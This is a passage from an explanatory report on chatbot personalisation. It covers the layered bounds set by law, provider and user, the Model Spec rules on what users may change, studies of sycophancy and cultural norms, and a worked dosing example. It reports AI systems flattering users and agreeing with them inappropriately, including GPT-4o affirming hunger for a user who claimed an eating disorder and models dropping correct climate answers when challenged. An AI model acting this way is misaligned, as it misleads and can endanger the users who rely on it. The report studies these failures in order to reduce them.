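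- The gain shrinks when the model receives data from a different person with similar interests.
- The people concerned judged new replies without knowing which were personalised.
- The competing replies are about the same length.
- The developer reports results for people who often disagree with the majority, as well as the average.

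## Deciding what may be personalised

A developer may be able to predict a user's preferences accurately and still have good reason not to follow all of them. A preference for short answers affects only the user, but a preference for always being told they are right can leave the user worse off, and a preference for insulting colleagues harms the colleagues.

| What the user wants changed | Case for following the user | Case against |
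|---|---|---|
| Style, such as tone or formality | Users know best what they like to read, and a bad guess is easy to correct | Warmth can turn into flattery, and a confident tone can make a guess sound like a fact |
| Level of detail | Experts and beginners need different explanations | A short answer can omit the one fact that matters |
| Value-laden advice | People have different moral and religious commitments, and a single default imposes somebody else's | Users may hear only arguments for what they already believe |
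| Factual claims | Which facts are relevant can depend on the user's country, health or job | Wanting a claim to be true doesn't make it true |
| Safety limits | Adults accept risks elsewhere in life, and a toxicologist needs information that most people don't | The user may be a child, in crisis or lying, and a chatbot can rarely check |
| Effects on other people | People have to write complaints, criticism and refusals that someone won't like | The people affected never agreed to the user's settings |

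A legal answer should depend on the law of the country where the user lives, not on the law the user would prefer.

### Bounds set by law, provider and user

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed dividing these decisions between three levels. National or international rules set restrictions that neither providers nor users can change. The company that provides the chatbot can add its own restrictions or requirements, and the user decides the rest. For example, a law might forbid help with fraud, a provider might also rule out sexual content, and a user might then ask for short answers from a Catholic perspective.

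"Personalisation within Bounds" argues that companies were already personalising chatbots, but to the tastes of the few workers who rated the replies, which it calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". It also lists the benefits and risks of fitting chatbots to users instead.

| Level | Benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Users need fewer prompts to get what they want | Giving feedback is unpaid work |
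| Individual | Replies are more useful | Users may become dependent, or have their biases reinforced |
| Individual | Users have more control over the model | The system may put people into categories without their consent |
| Individual | Users feel more understood | They may treat the chatbot as human, become attached to it and reveal private information |
| Society | Chatbots work better for disabled people and speakers of neglected dialects | People who can't afford them fall further behind |
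| Society | No single set of values dominates | Groups drift apart and share less common ground |
| Society | More people influence how AI behaves | Some use that influence for fraud or disinformation |
| Society | Workers become more productive | Some jobs disappear, and separate training and storage for each user cost energy |

Better technology won't remove all of these risks, because some of them arise when personalisation works well. The more useful a chatbot is to someone, the easier it is to depend on it. Feedback can also narrow what a person sees, since users can rate only the replies they receive, and those ratings determine the replies they get next.

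The value of the legal level depends on the government that sets it, which could use it to protect children or to ban criticism of itself. Laws also differ between countries, so a provider with users worldwide would need several sets of bounds.

### What OpenAI's rules let users change

OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority in a similar way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains how a user can change each kind of rule.

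| Kind of rule | Example | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Users and developers can't change it |
| Default that protects trust | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone and style | An instruction, or just signs of what the user prefers |

OpenAI justifies the middle row by saying that a model's stance on facts "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Users who have to ask for a change know that they are getting one.

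A user's rating is a sign of what they like, but it isn't an instruction. Under these rules, a vector learned from ratings could make replies more formal, but it shouldn't make the model take the user's side on abortion. P-DPO, which learns such vectors, doesn't distinguish between the two and adjusts any feature of the reply that predicts the user's choices.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The update drops most of the detailed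 style rules so that style can adapt to the user. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one on a guess that they would like to hear it.

A new part covers what the model remembers about people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) picks out several of its principles:

- A request made in one situation does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
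- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction from the same level or a higher one.
- The model should not use information just because it has it. If a user once mentioned being pregnant, a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it.

The main difference from the 2023 proposal is that Kirk and colleagues give the highest level to national or international rules, while OpenAI writes its own hard rules, some of which tell the model not to break the law. Voters cannot replace a company that sets bad bounds, as they can a government. OpenAI does limit itself publicly in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes human safety and human rights as "paramount" in a set of red-line principles. Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook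 around five core values* that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue. With a list of rules, users can check in advance what they are allowed to change. A model that relies on good judgement may handle unforeseen requests better, but its answers are harder to predict. Both kinds of document describe only how a company intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

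### When people like what may not be good for them

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

Users' feedback had probably contributed to the sycophancy. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI had begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version had done well when tested against the old one on users, although some expert testers thought the chatbot seemed "slightly off".

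*PRISM-X* measured a similar effect in its trial with returning PRISM raters. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned praise) and relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences). The researchers estimated how participants' ratings changed with each trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

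| Trait | Change after fine-tuning (scale of 1 to 10) | Change in participants' rating per extra point (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Willingness to take a position | −0.11 | No detectable change |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait mattered. Sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 rating points, relationship-seeking for 0.7 and specificity for 2.2. The fine-tuned models were rated about 6.9 points higher than the other two on average. If the traits caused the higher ratings, sycophancy and relationship-seeking would together explain about a quarter of that lead, and specificity about a third.

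These figures compare the two fine-tuned models with the other two, so they don't show that the personal vectors made flattery worse, since models can also learn flattery from pooled ratings. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it repeated the grading, but it could still be consistently wrong about which praise is excessive.

A single session can't show whether participants would have been better off with a less agreeable model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers that give some evidence of harm. One, by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), reports that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to act for the good of others. The other, in *Nature*, shows that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. On personalisation itself, even the five-day trial at Google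 DeepMind was too short to show how using a personalised chatbot for years affects someone.

### Where unwarranted agreement comes from

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model check whether each user's claim deserved agreement before it judged the reply. They looked for pressure to agree in people's preferences, the instructions given to AI judges, and information about the user.

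The analysis began with 41,783 examples from Anthropic's HH data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the preferred and rejected replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

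The datasets differed sharply on moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, raters chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. Differences in the raters' tasks and in the replies they were shown may explain this, so developers can probably reduce the pressure on models to agree by changing how they collect preferences.

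For the second part, the researchers trained a small Llama model using an AI judge with written grading criteria. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded replies that validated the user's views. Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposites. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment shows that kind-sounding criteria can teach sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

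The largest effect came from personal information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages to tempt a model into agreeing with particular invented users, then gave these messages to 14 models, varying the material placed before each message.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A short profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
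| The profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 |

Every model became more sycophantic when given the user's own profile, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Extra text alone can't explain the increase, because neither a stranger's profile nor a long technical conversation produced it. A developer could therefore leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

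The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time, so its error rate was larger than the effect. This matters less if the grader made similar errors with and without a profile, because those errors would cancel out in the comparison. The users were invented, though, and the messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add personalisation features that gave users more control. These results suggest that the kind of personalisation matters. A setting that lets users ask for frank criticism could reduce flattery, while a profile that includes their beliefs could increase it.

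### When a preference departs from local custom

A guest at a meal in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, used situations like this to test whether models follow the custom or the person's preference. They took customs from two existing datasets covering many countries and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each one.

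Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference most often, while Mistral almost always followed the custom. Most models allowed the preference more often when the other person in the scene also preferred to ignore the custom, but Mistral's answers hardly changed. Models were more likely to allow preferences about identity, health or frank communication than those about habit or convenience.

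Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for changing people's age and 0.7% for changing their gender. Models allowed more personal freedom in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and gave more weight to custom in much of Asia and the Middle East. This could reflect real differences in how strict customs are, or stereotypes in the training data. If the cause is stereotypes, a user in Jakarta unjustifiably gets less say than a user in Toronto.

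In a human study covering five countries, people agreed least when judging situations in their own culture. A model that enforces a local custom may therefore be enforcing something local people dispute. The models often picked the same option as the majority but were poor at matching how divided people were, with a best correlation of 0.24.

The test allowed only two answers, and most of the models were small, although larger ones showed similar patterns. In practice, a chatbot can explain the custom and how seriously people are likely to take it. That is more useful than either rule because the guest can then decide whether to risk offending their host.

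### Autonomy, echo chambers and other people

The strongest reason for following users' preferences is that they are entitled to run their own lives. Many also want more tailored help. In *PRISM-X*, the share of participants whose written instructions asked for personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

The opposing worry is that people sometimes ask for things they will regret. In its October Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI warns against both a model that seeks immediate approval, which lets people down, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which takes the decision away from them. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have missed and then leave the choice to them. For example, it could suggest waiting until the morning before sending an angry email.

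This approach works well if the user can think the matter over and the model raises it only once. A reminder before every email would be paternalistic and annoying. The approach is less convincing for someone in a mental health crisis, whose request may not reflect what they would want a week later and who may not get the chance to reverse the decision.

Another worry is that people will hear only their own views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a post quoted by Willison, a software developer. Sycophancy affects factual answers too. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth,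 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when researchers objected.

These studies measured what models wrote, not whether users' opinions became more extreme. Kirk and colleagues' argument about polarisation relies largely on comparisons with social media. Giving everyone the same chatbot also has a drawback, since millions of people would get the same default view of contested questions. A reasonable compromise is to let people ask for a conservative or a socialist argument, but not to let the model use their profile to show them only that argument.

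A user's autonomy is a much weaker argument for personalisation when the reply affects someone else. OpenAI's rules generally let users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun, but a user who wants insults to send to a classmate can't consent on the classmate's behalf.

A good test for personalised text is whether it would be acceptable whoever had asked for it. This is better than banning anything that might hurt someone, which would rule out honest references and bad restaurant reviews. Under this test, personal preferences can make a complaint more polite or more cutting, but they can't justify a false accusation. Mowshowitz regrets that the October Spec moved the rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. Since side effects often fall on other people, the remaining hard rules have to protect them.

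### One request at every level

Suppose an adult with toothache took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago. They ask whether they can take two more, and add, "Be blunt and skip the warnings." Standard UK advice is to leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight of these tablets in 24 hours.

- **Law:** It has little to say about tone, but it may regulate software sold for medical use and restrict how the provider stores health information.
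- **Provider:** Bluntness is a matter of style, so the user can have it. If the conversation suggests that the user wants to take an overdose, the provider's safety rules should take priority.
- **Developer:** A pharmacy's app could require every answer about doses to include the daily maximum, and the user couldn't remove it.
- **User:** They can do without sympathy, background and a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor.

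A good reply would be, "No. Wait until four hours after your last dose, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." The reply should keep the limit because it is part of the answer. If the user responds that twelve tablets would be fine for someone their size, the model should disagree, however much the user dislikes it.

If the user mentioned liver disease last week, the model should bring it up, because the usual dose may not be safe for them. The model should not treat "skip the warnings" as a permanent setting, because someone who asks about chest pain a month later still needs to be told to call an ambulance.

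Learning from ratings makes this harder. If the user gives low scores to every reply with a warning, a personal reward model may learn to avoid all warnings, including the important ones. The table gives hypothetical scores out of 10 for three replies.

| Reply | Personal score | Safety score | Personal score plus a tenth of safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, take two more." | 9 | 1 | 9.1 |
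| "No", with the two limits | 8 | 9 | 8.9 |
| The same advice with a paragraph of disclaimers | 3 | 9 | 3.9 |

If the developer adds the scores together in this way, the dangerous reply wins. Giving safety more weight would fix this case, but a strong enough personal preference could still outweigh it in another. The alternative is to treat safety as a condition:

$$\max_y \; r_u(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(y) \geq t$$

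Here $r_u(y)$ is user $u$'s personal score for reply $y$, $s(y)$ is a safety score that is the same for every user, and $t$ is the minimum safety score the developer will accept. If $t = 7$, the first reply is excluded and the blunt, accurate one is chosen. The developer also needs a fallback for when no reply meets the minimum, and the condition helps only if a reply containing a dangerous dose gets a low safety score.
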